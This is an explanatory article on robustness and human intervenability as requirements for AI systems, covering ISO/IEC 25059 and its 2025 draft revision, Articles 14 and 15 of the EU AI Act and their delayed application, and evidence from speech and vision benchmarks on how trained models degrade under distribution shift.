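# Robustness and human intervention as reliability and security requirements for AI systems

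## What the standards and laws ask for

Engineers judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly by their robustness and intervenability. A system is robust to the degree that it keeps giving correct results when its inputs or surroundings change, and intervenable to the degree that its operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) included both qualities in ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems published in June 2023. The standard for ordinary software that ISO/IEC 25059 builds on does not include either. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires similar qualities in systems that it classes as high-risk, but these parts of the Act do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

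Most of the systems at issue contain a trained model. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, the parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers then run the finished model on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training, and count how often it is right. The AI Act, as reproduced by the regulation-tracking service Digital Policy Alert, similarly defines training data as data used to fit the parameters and testing data as data used for an independent check before the system goes on the market. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A delivery robot that has stopped recognising pedestrians is a hazard for as long as it is moving, even if it has not yet hit anyone.

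### How a quality standard works

A quality standard like ISO/IEC 25059 gives developers, buyers and testers a shared vocabulary for specifying what they want and a checklist for finding what they have forgotten, which is roughly how ISO/IEC (2023) describe its purpose. Its use is voluntary, and it sets no pass mark for robustness or intervenability.

The standard belongs to the ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). SQuaRE divides quality into broad characteristics, such as reliability and security, and divides each of these into sub-characteristics. An evaluator then picks one or more measures for each sub-characteristic. Suppose a railway buys a system that spots cracks in track from photographs. The characteristic is reliability, the sub-characteristic is robustness, and the measure might be the share of cracks found in rain-blurred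 photographs divided by the share found in clear ones. If the system finds 96% in clear photographs and 90% in blurred ones, the measure is about 0.94. The railway decides whether that is good enough. The measures come from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, and ISO has already begun a second edition of it.

ISO/IEC 25059 extends a version of ISO/IEC 25010, the quality model for ordinary software, that had eight characteristics. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) describes how the committee kept all eight, added five sub-characteristics under four of them, and reworded an existing sub-characteristic, functional correctness. A second edition of 25059, still in draft, changes some of the names and adds a ninth characteristic.

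| Characteristic, 2023 edition | Name in the 2025 draft | Sub-characteristics added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | same | Functional adaptability |
| Performance efficiency | same | Environmental sustainability (draft only) |
| Compatibility | same | none |
| Usability | Interaction capability | User controllability, transparency |
| Reliability | same | Robustness |
| Security | same | Intervenability |
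| Maintainability | same | none |
| Portability | Flexibility | none |
| (absent) | Safety | none |

The committee extended the model because AI systems can replace human decisions, rely on noisy or incomplete data, be probabilistic and adapt while in operation. ISO/IEC warn that whether such a system achieves what its makers planned "may not always be measurable by conventional approaches to software testing".

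### Robustness, and the dispute over where it belongs

The standard defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". Functional correctness, a term from ordinary software, means giving the right results with the precision needed. The committee notes that AI systems using machine learning do not usually get everything right, and that their developers expect a certain rate of error. A robust system therefore has to maintain its level of correctness, even though that level may be well short of perfect. For example, if one model reads 99% of road signs correctly in clear weather and 80% in fog, and another reads 95% and 94%, the second is more robust, although it is less correct in clear weather. ISO/IEC accept that developers may have to trade one quality against the other.

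No system could maintain functional correctness under literally "any circumstances", but the definition asks about the "degree" to which a system does so. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, traced the wording through a 2022 draft of 25059 to an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terms, which had "ability" instead of "degree". In their reading, the change makes robustness something that an evaluator has to measure. The published version of 25059 also replaced the 2022 draft's "level of performance" with functional correctness, because the committee thought "performance" was too general.

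Under the definition stands a list of circumstances. It begins with inputs, which may be:

- unseen, meaning absent from the training data;
- biased, meaning skewed in a way that misrepresents the world they come from;
- adversarial, meaning that someone designed them to make the model err;
- invalid, such as an empty image or a date in the wrong field.

The next entry is external interference. Up to this point the list is clear enough and covers most of what engineers test. The last two entries are odd. One is environmental conditions "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability", which are qualities of a system and not conditions around it. The other is attributes related to the system's proper operation as its developers intend it. Both make more sense when read alongside ISO/IEC TR 24028, an older technical report on trustworthy AI, from 2020. As Wang and colleagues summarise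 that report, robustness includes resilience, reliability and perhaps other attributes that bear on whether a system operates as its developers intended. The drafters seem to have carried phrases from that description into a list of circumstances, where they do not fit. This makes the scheme circular, because the tree treats robustness as a part of reliability while the list includes reliability under robustness.

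The standards disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 puts robustness under reliability, alongside qualities such as availability and fault tolerance, while ISO/IEC TR 24028 and the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989 put reliability under robustness. Wang and colleagues find the first arrangement reasonable. Reliability concerns specified functions under specified conditions, but the functions of an AI system are hard to specify, so any assurance that it is reliable has to include some account of how it copes with change.

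The case for the other order rests on the wording. "Any circumstances" includes the specified conditions, so a system that stays correct in all circumstances must also stay correct in the specified ones. But reliability in SQuaRE also covers whether the system is running and whether it recovers after a failure. A model that reads road signs well in fog may run on a server that crashes every afternoon. Neither quality, then, seems to wholly contain the other, and Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody yet fully understands the relationship. Anyone drafting a contract would do best to name the sub-characteristic and the conditions rather than assume that "reliable" implies "robust" or the reverse.

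### Intervenability and its neighbours

Intervenability is classed under security, which makes sense because people other than the operator might want to get hold of the stop control. It is the degree to which an operator can intervene in the system's functioning "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". Because the definition includes hazard, the operator of the delivery robot should be able to act once the robot has stopped recognising pedestrians, before anyone is injured.

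ISO/IEC consider two abilities key to intervenability: people must be able to observe the system's state and to move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. How much of each ability a system needs depends on the situations in which people will use it. The definition also includes timing, so a stop command that takes effect only after a collision does not add to intervenability.

Intervenability is easy to confuse with two other sub-characteristics. User controllability, which the 2023 edition places under usability, is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. Both require timely intervention, but user controllability applies even when there is no risk of harm. Operability, an older term from ordinary software, covers the attributes that make a system possible to operate and control, especially its user interface. ISO/IEC call intervenability "more fundamental"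 than operability because its purpose is to keep the system from doing harm. In a driverless taxi, user controllability lets a passenger change the destination halfway, an easy-to-use touchscreen contributes to operability, and intervenability lets a control-room supervisor stop the car at the kerb if a sensor fails.

The example also separates the operator from the user, which 25059 does not do in its own list of terms. The operator is usually understood to be whoever runs the system and is responsible for its conduct, and the user is whoever it serves. One person is often both. The one who intervenes does not always have to be human. The committee's explanation of user controllability refers to "a human or another external agent", which could include a second program that monitors the first.

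### The second edition

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is processing a draft revision, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), in parallel with ISO. The draft went out for comment and vote on 18 December 2025, and voting closed on 12 March 2026. It leaves the definitions of robustness and intervenability unchanged but revises the quality characteristics listed alongside them, because the parent standard for ordinary software was revised in 2023.

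Under security, intervenability now sits alongside resistance, a sub-characteristic that in the parent standard means withstanding attack. An adversarial input could count against both a system's robustness, under reliability, and its resistance, under security, so an evaluator will have to decide where to report it. The draft also has safety as a separate characteristic, with five parts: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Fail safe is the closest of these to intervenability. Both bring the system to a safe state, but a fail-safe system does this itself when something breaks, while intervenability depends on an operator. The committee left intervenability under security, although a first-time reader might well look for it under safety.

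The draft also defines terms for intervening. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control, and a control point is a part of the system's interface where controls can take effect, such as a switch or a function. These terms connect 25059 to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability. The text still had errors when it went to the vote. For example, the note under the verb "control" is about social amenities, cultural life and citizen engagement, and was evidently pasted from the entry on social sustainability.

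The second edition has not been published yet. In June 2026 ISO listed it at the close of voting. It has probably advanced since then, because by September arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from a software-architecture project, described it as a final draft, the last stage before publication. CEN plans to publish the European version in July 2027. Until then the 2023 edition remains current, and Europe has had an identical version, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024), since August 2024.

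### Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act

ISO/IEC 25059 is a voluntary standard, but two articles of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) cover nearly the same topics and are legally binding.

Article 14 is about human oversight. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop a system or put their name to it) must design high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures may be built into the system, or they may be steps for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. Either way they must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

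- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it has produced;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

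Only the last of these is intervenability in the standard's sense, and its phrase about a safe state is close to the standard's wording. In most respects Article 14 goes further, since it also covers what the overseers know and how they interpret the output. It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so an overseer may have to reverse the rejection of a job application, not just halt a machine. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift that rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

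Article 14 does not mention timeliness, which is central to the standard's definition, so the law is less demanding on this point. Oversight that always comes too late is arguably not "effective", but the article does not make this explicit. It also treats oversight partly as a backup to the Act's other requirements, including robustness, aimed in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met them.

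Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the system should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. There must also be measures against attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data or the model.

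ISO/IEC 25059 treats adversarial inputs as a matter of robustness, and therefore of reliability, while the EU AI Act treats them as a matter of cybersecurity. The standard places human intervention under security, whereas the Act covers human oversight in a separate article. They also use the word "operator" differently. In the Act it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, so an operator may be a wholesaler who has never seen the system running. The standard's operator is closer to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" in Article 14 of the Act.

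Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no figure. Its second paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies that specialise in measurement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examined these provisions because legal scholars had paid them little attention, and found a number of legal problems and shortcomings. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that has to cover both exam-marking software and medical devices, but it makes the requirement depend heavily on whatever technical standards supply the detail.

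### Which systems, and from when

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs third-party assessment. The Estonian standards body EVS gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk fields. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), notes that the Act excludes systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those developed solely for scientific research.

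The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. It kept the wording of Articles 14 and 15 but postponed their application to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The legislators said they did this mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that were to supervise the rules.

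The amendment also affects how many systems the two articles will ever cover. A system already on the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit is enough to qualify for this exemption, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring system in November 2027 may go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14 or Article 15. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

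Articles 14 and 15 no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements for AI into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products in the main part of Annex I, the Commission may limit how far the two articles apply where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. A system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the EU's 2024 regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the provider must still show robustness separately.

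### The late European standards

A provider can show compliance with the Act in any way that convinces the authorities, but it is easier to use a harmonised standard. This is a European standard written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to one, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Neither ISO/IEC 25059 nor its European version is a harmonised standard.

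The Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. European Commission guidance lists human oversight, accuracy and robustness among the subjects requested. The two bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. The bodies missed it whichever date is correct. In October 2025 they had adopted exceptional measures, which included handing six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

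According to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard had been published by October 2026, EN 18286 on quality management, and the rest were still in development. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its procedures, documents and responsibilities. This is useful, but a company with an exemplary quality management system can still make a product that fails in difficult conditions such as fog.

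The drafts closest to Articles 14 and 15 have been slower, and their numbering has changed. In November 2025 Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, listed one draft for logging, transparency and human oversight together and another, prEN 18229-2, for accuracy and robustness. By September 2026 the first had split into three, with human oversight as prEN 18229-3 and transparency as prEN 18229-2, so a draft number in an older source may now refer to a different subject. The logging part went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, had gone out three weeks earlier, with publication planned for January 2027. A provider preparing now for December 2027 has to work out from Articles 14 and 15 what level of robustness is "appropriate" and what would make oversight "effective".

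## Why changed inputs matter more for AI than for conventional software

Any software can fail when its inputs change. Engineers can usually tell which changes are safe for an ordinary program by reading its specification and code, but they mostly cannot do this for a trained model. That difference is much of the reason for treating robustness as a separate requirement for AI.

### What a passed test shows

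Suppose a bus company specifies that passengers under 16 pay half fare. The programmer writes one branch for ages below 16 and another for everyone else. Every age from 16 up follows the same path through the code, so a tester who has tried 16 and 40 has good reason to expect the right fare at 41. Trying 15 as well shows that the boundary is in the right place. A few tests can therefore represent all passengers.

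No specification defines exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a picture. A trained pedestrian detector puts every picture through the same calculations, so a tester cannot use the code to divide inputs into classes. If the detector finds a woman with an umbrella, it will probably find a man with an umbrella too, but nothing guarantees this. It may even miss the same woman one step further along the pavement.

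*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) examines how this affects the SQuaRE series of quality standards. Many SQuaRE measures count functions. For example, functional correctness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number considered. Both numbers are easy to find for a fare calculator, but B is unclear for a pedestrian detector, because finding pedestrians could be one function or hundreds (children, old people, people with bags). A is also unclear, because the model can succeed and fail on what looks like the same function.

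They conclude that "robustness is prerequisite for quality evaluation based on specifications". An evaluator who tests a few inputs and declares a function correct assumes that it behaves the same way on untested inputs. This is mostly true of ordinary software, so the assumption goes unmentioned. It may be false for an AI model, in which case a passed test is evidence about little more than the input tested. Their conclusion gives robustness a bigger role than ISO/IEC 25059 later did.

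In a companion paper, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) estimated how much of SQuaRE has this problem. They checked each of the 366 quantities used in SQuaRE's measures against four weaknesses of trained models: no requirements specification, no design specification, poor interpretability and poor robustness. They found problems in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations, and none involved measures of speed or compatibility. But 15 of the 20 came from the missing requirements specification or poor robustness, and these affect both A and B in the formula for functional correctness. The count depends on judgement. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae found no problem with any security measure, whereas Kuwajima and Ishikawa thought that adversarial inputs affected one of them, the measure of data integrity.

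Measures of the code help even less. A common one, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program, and a program with a high score is hard to test and maintain. The fare function has two paths, but a neural network, the usual kind of trained model, has one whatever its parameters are, so a good detector and a useless one get the same score. Counting parameters or layers measures size, but as Kuwajima and Ishikawa point out, two models with identical structure can behave quite differently. They proposed measuring robustness as a kind of "behavioral complexity" and classifying it under maintainability.

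### Splitting the data into small functions

Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose splitting the test data. Experts in the application divide the vague function "detect pedestrians" into many smaller ones, such as detecting children in rain, and evaluators report results for each. The test data then serve partly as a specification. They add that each result should come with a measure of its uncertainty, because even on a small function the model will be right only some of the time.

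Kuwajima and colleagues sketch such a specification for a car. Fine days make up 40% of the test pictures, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. By day the model has to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians about and missing them matters more. At night it has to recognise 85% of each. A buyer can challenge these specific figures, which isn't possible with a single accuracy score on a set of photographs that nobody has described.

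The number of parts grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each give over a million combinations, and most will have no pictures in them. There is no part for an attribute that nobody thought of. Even within a part such as "children in rain", one success does not show that the model will handle the other pictures correctly. The evaluator therefore gets an error rate for each part, whereas a tester of ordinary software, such as the fare calculator, can often say that the function works.

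### Error as an average over inputs

An error rate is an average, and it depends on what goes into the average. In symbols, a model's expected error is

R = Σ p(x) · e(x)

where x is an input, p(x) is how often that input turns up, and e(x) is the model's error on it. Training settles e, at least while the right answers stay the same. The world outside settles p. If the frequencies change from p to q, the expected error changes by Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · e(x). This is zero if the model errs equally often on everything, or if the changes happen to cancel, and otherwise the error moves.

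Take an invented speech recogniser that gets 6% of men's words wrong and 12% of women's.

| Words spoken by men | Words spoken by women | Calculation | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 12% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 12% | 10.8% |

The model is the same in every row. If a developer tested it on an even mix and then sold it to a call centre where most callers are women, they would have promised 9% and delivered 10.8%, even though the software had no bug.

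ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of robustness, describes a similar case (ISO, 2025). A recogniser is meant for equal numbers of men and women, but in practice 80% of the people it is used on are men. The draft calls the resulting change in performance "a robustness concern". With the numbers above, performance would improve, so the concern is presumably that the test result no longer describes how the system performs in use, whether better or worse.

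If only the mix of callers changes, the error stays between 6% and 12%, and anyone who knows the two rates can work out the new average in advance. But in practice the rates themselves often change too. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, found that one recent recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 6.8% of men's words and 3.1% of women's wrong on one set of recordings, and 8.0% of each on another. Men also had the higher error rate with every system in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), though not always by a significant margin. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of medical conversations in Indian languages, women had the higher error rate in Hindi with all the models based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. So a developer cannot measure the error rates for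 men and women once and then reweight them for each new customer.

### Four kinds of change

Inputs can change in several ways, and each affects the formula differently:

- A new mix of familiar inputs changes p and leaves e alone, as in the call centre.
- New kinds of input give weight to values of x that the developers never tested, so nobody knows e for them. ISO give the example of a recogniser built for the German of Germany that meets Austrian speakers.
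- A changed relation between input and right answer alters e for inputs that look just as they did before. After a change in tax law, a model that sorts letters may send a familiar question to the wrong office.
- Corrupted input has its old content in damaged form, as when a cheap microphone adds noise. Engineers imitate this with perturbations, which are defined changes to an input such as added noise or a rotation. Adversarial inputs are often perturbations too.

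All of these changes are usually called distribution shift, although strictly speaking a new tax law changes the correct answers and not the mix of letters. Statisticians call a change in the input distribution p alone covariate shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and answers concept drift. Engineers use the terms more loosely, and Kuwajima and colleagues treat them as synonyms.

A changed relation can be the hardest to notice because its cause may not appear in the input. The taxpayer's letter does not mention that the law has changed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines such variables, which a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text) cannot infer from its input. Evaluators who correct only for visible differences between old and new text can overestimate the model's performance.

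### How much recent models lose

Researchers have documented the effect for years. In 2019, the ImageNet-C benchmark tested image classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts the best-known early result in speech recognition, from Koenecke and colleagues in 2020. Five commercial systems got an average of 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the problem lay in how the systems handled the sound.

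In 2026, Ginjala and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with nine speech recognisers from three generations. They ran each on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks, and on Fair-Speech, about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading set sentences on mobile devices. The error rate is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken.

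| Recogniser | Error on LibriSpeech | Error on Fair-Speech | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 1.79% | 32.15% | 18-fold |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.92% | 7.79% | 4-fold |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.60% | 4.73% | 3-fold |

On LibriSpeech the three models are almost level, and a buyer with only those figures might well choose on price. On Fair-Speech the worst makes nearly seven times as many errors as the best. wav2vec2 learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech's training recordings, while Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, so broader training data seems to explain much of the difference. But the models also differ in design, and Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of design from that of training data.

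Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, it was 8.5%, against 2.8% for white speakers. Compared with the 2020 figures, the gap has shrunk from 16 points to about 6, but the ratio has grown from less than 2 to about 3. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but it suggests that error rates have fallen for everyone, and proportionally more for white speakers.

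In speech recognition, conditions can matter more than the speaker. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildASR, a test built from real human speech in four languages, and reports results for seven widely used systems. On clean read speech, the average error was 5.7%. One perturbation inserts three or five bursts of noise, each under half a second, between stretches of speech and leaves the words alone. It raised the average error from 4.1% to 6.7% in English read speech, but from 19.9% to 87.6% in English conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the error exceeded 100%, which is possible because words added by the system count as errors. A developer who tested the noise only on read speech would have concluded that it was nearly harmless.

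Every speech recognition system had trouble with children's English. The lowest error was 18.2%, while older and accented speakers of English mostly caused no difficulty. Human listeners could follow the recordings well enough, with an average error of 4.7% on samples from the test. Artificial voices are a poor substitute for real ones, since Whisper's error was only 3.7% on computer-generated child speech but 21.7% on real child speech.

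The Chinese results are further evidence that training data matters. On regional Mandarin accents, Qwen2-Audio had an error of 7.5%, while the other six systems had between 38% and 63%. Tay and colleagues think Qwen2-Audio's training data probably covered Chinese more broadly. The system did badly on Japanese and Korean.

Human intuition is a poor guide to which changes to an image will matter to an AI model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 ways of altering the picture. Mild changes lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in roughly 65% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. But mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through slightly frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10. The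 largest single drop was 34 points. The researchers suspect the cause is how these models cut a picture into small patches, since glass blur distorts the shapes within a patch and darkening leaves them intact.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Saxena and colleagues counted how often an alteration reduced a model's accuracy by more than a tenth. On the more visual of their two tests, this happened 3.8% of the time for the Qwen3-VL models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and 5.3% of the time for the one with 8 billion. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that larger models can change their answers more often than smaller ones. With text laid over the images, a model with half a billion parameters changed 8.6% of its answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family changed 12.6%. The larger model was more accurate to begin with, so some of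 the difference may be because it had more right answers to lose.

Results for speech recognition are similarly mixed. Whisper's error rate on Fair-Speech fell from 11.5% to 8.8% to 7.8% as model size increased. On Indian-accented English, it fell from 17.6% to 13.2%, then rose to 19.0% in the largest version. About half of that version's errors were words nobody had spoken.

Broader training data has probably narrowed the gap considerably, and larger models have narrowed it only sometimes, but neither had closed it by the first half of 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitoring Google's language models, similarly reports that training on very large datasets has generally made models more robust, but that many shifts still cause trouble in live products, including very long inputs and long conversations. Newer models will have improved on some of these figures,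 but developers would still have to measure by how much, because good results under one condition have been a poor guide to results under another.

### The Ariane 5 objection

Conventional software also fails on changed inputs. On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, a loss that press reports put at half a billion dollars. Engineers had carried over the code at fault almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. It had worked well there for years, but it failed on Ariane 5 because its input was different.

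The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a calculation that had no purpose after liftoff. A navigation unit calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value no longer fitted. The unit signalled an error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

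The Ariane 5 failure was effectively a case of distribution shift, so conventional software is not immune to it. But the engineers could have stated the assumption that failed and checked it. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that the original analysis was right, because the horizontal value could not overflow on Ariane 4's path, and that the mistake was to reuse the code without attaching this assumption to it. They write the assumption as a precondition (a condition that must hold before a piece of code runs), which requires that the horizontal value not exceed a stated maximum. A program can check this during a test, and a reviewer can compare the maximum with the planned flight path.

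It is less certain that anyone would have checked. Meyer's company sold a programming language with built-in preconditions, and other engineers disputed at the time that preconditions would have saved the rocket. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also thought that a declared limitation would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory, and that a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the fault. Nobody ran such a test because the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification.

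An equivalent check is hard to write for a speech recogniser. A rule that the sound file must have 16,000 samples a second is easy to state and check, but it excludes very little that matters. A rule that the speaker must be an adult is closer to what the developers need, but no simple comparison can check it. They would have to train a second model to guess the speaker's age, and that model would make errors too. Even a perfect age check would not separate the inputs that work from those that fail, as a check on Ariane can, because every value up to 32,767 converts correctly there and every value above it fails. A recogniser makes errors with both adults and children, though more often on some kinds of input than others.

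Engineers can usually work out which inputs a conventional program can handle by reading the code and reasoning about it, whereas they usually have to test an AI model to find out. The difference is one of degree, because some conventional programs, such as weather simulations, also have blurry limits, and some of a model's limits are sharp.

### Why the failure is often silent

The conversion in Ariane's navigation unit raised an error, which the unit recorded and reported, although the rest of the system then made things worse. A trained model on its own seldom gives such a signal, because it performs the same arithmetic on a photograph of thick fog as on one of a street. A classifier with only the labels "pedestrian" and "vehicle" will assign one of them to a fallen tree. Kuwajima and Ishikawa mention that image models can also be wrong with high confidence, so the confidence score is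 not a dependable warning. Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it can also miss some.

Failures are especially hard to notice in models that produce text, because the output remains fluent. In an example from Ginjala and colleagues, an Indian-accented speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper-large-v3 transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Anyone reading only the transcript would have no reason to doubt it. Tay and colleagues describe "no I can" turning into "no I can't", which reverses the meaning but counts as only one small mistake in the error rate. They worry most about voice assistants that act on what they transcribe. If a speaker is cut off after "delete", a system that completes the phrase as "delete all" could do real damage before anyone looks at the text.

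People who use the system day to day also have no correct answers to compare its output with. The owners of a test set can calculate an error rate because the set includes correct transcripts, but the call centre has only the recogniser's version of each conversation. The recogniser's error rate could rise from 9% to 10.8% without changing anything on the supervisor's screen, and the first sign might be a customer complaining that the company had sent the wrong part.

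## Measuring robustness by testing

ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness in terms of "any circumstances", and nobody can test all of them. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10^120 possible versions. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021), an overview of ways to assess neural networks, acknowledges that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance. Mathematical proofs can give some guarantees, but only for limited kinds of change.

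Tests can still check a narrower claim. As an example of a goal that is too vague, ISO gives the requirement that a network be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. The same network could meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the evaluator picked. A testable goal specifies the domain (the inputs the system is meant for, defined by their attributes and limits), the perturbation, the measure and the threshold. For example, a railway might require that rain on the lens reduce the share of cracks found in daytime photographs by no more than five percentage points. A system that found 96% of cracks in clear photographs and 90% in rain-blurred ones would fail this test, but it would pass if the railway allowed seven points.

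### Normal conditions first

ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO, 2024), the guide to evaluating systems against ISO/IEC 25059, advises evaluators to start with normal operating conditions, which already vary a lot. A track inspection train, for example, works in sun and drizzle and on new and worn rails. Evaluators check that the training and test data cover this range, write test scenarios for it, and use simulation where they lack real examples.

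Evaluators next test the system on rare and abnormal events, such as a snowstorm in the train example. They increase the stress until they find the system's breaking points, then decide whether it is robust enough for what it may meet in future. Finally, they test it against attacks, such as false cracks that a vandal has painted on the rail. For outputs with low confidence, ISO also recommends a backup, such as a simpler model or a queue for human review. The guide gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these depend on the system.

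### From design to retirement

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated December 2025, sets out a fuller procedure. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development in June.

Developers first describe the domain and list the perturbations that the system should withstand. They can work from the top down, by breaking the domain into parts. For a self-driving car, these parts include weather, lighting and road conditions, which suggest perturbations such as fog and glare. Developers can also work from the bottom up, by collecting failures in the field and looking for unforeseen perturbations. ISO recommends the top-down method at the outset, when there are no field failures to collect.

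Developers may also need to specify how the output should respond to changes in the input. A stability requirement forbids any change, so a sign classified as "50" in sunshine must also be classified as "50" in rain. A sensitivity requirement allows change within limits, so an estimate of the distance to the next car might shift by half a metre in fog. The developers then set a threshold for each test and justify it in writing before the test begins.

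Evaluators test each perturbation separately wherever possible, and then in meaningful combinations, which can lower performance much more. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made pairs of superficial changes to exam questions, such as adding typos and stray quotation marks, and tested the language model Qwen3-8B on them. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and the order of the two changes affected the result.

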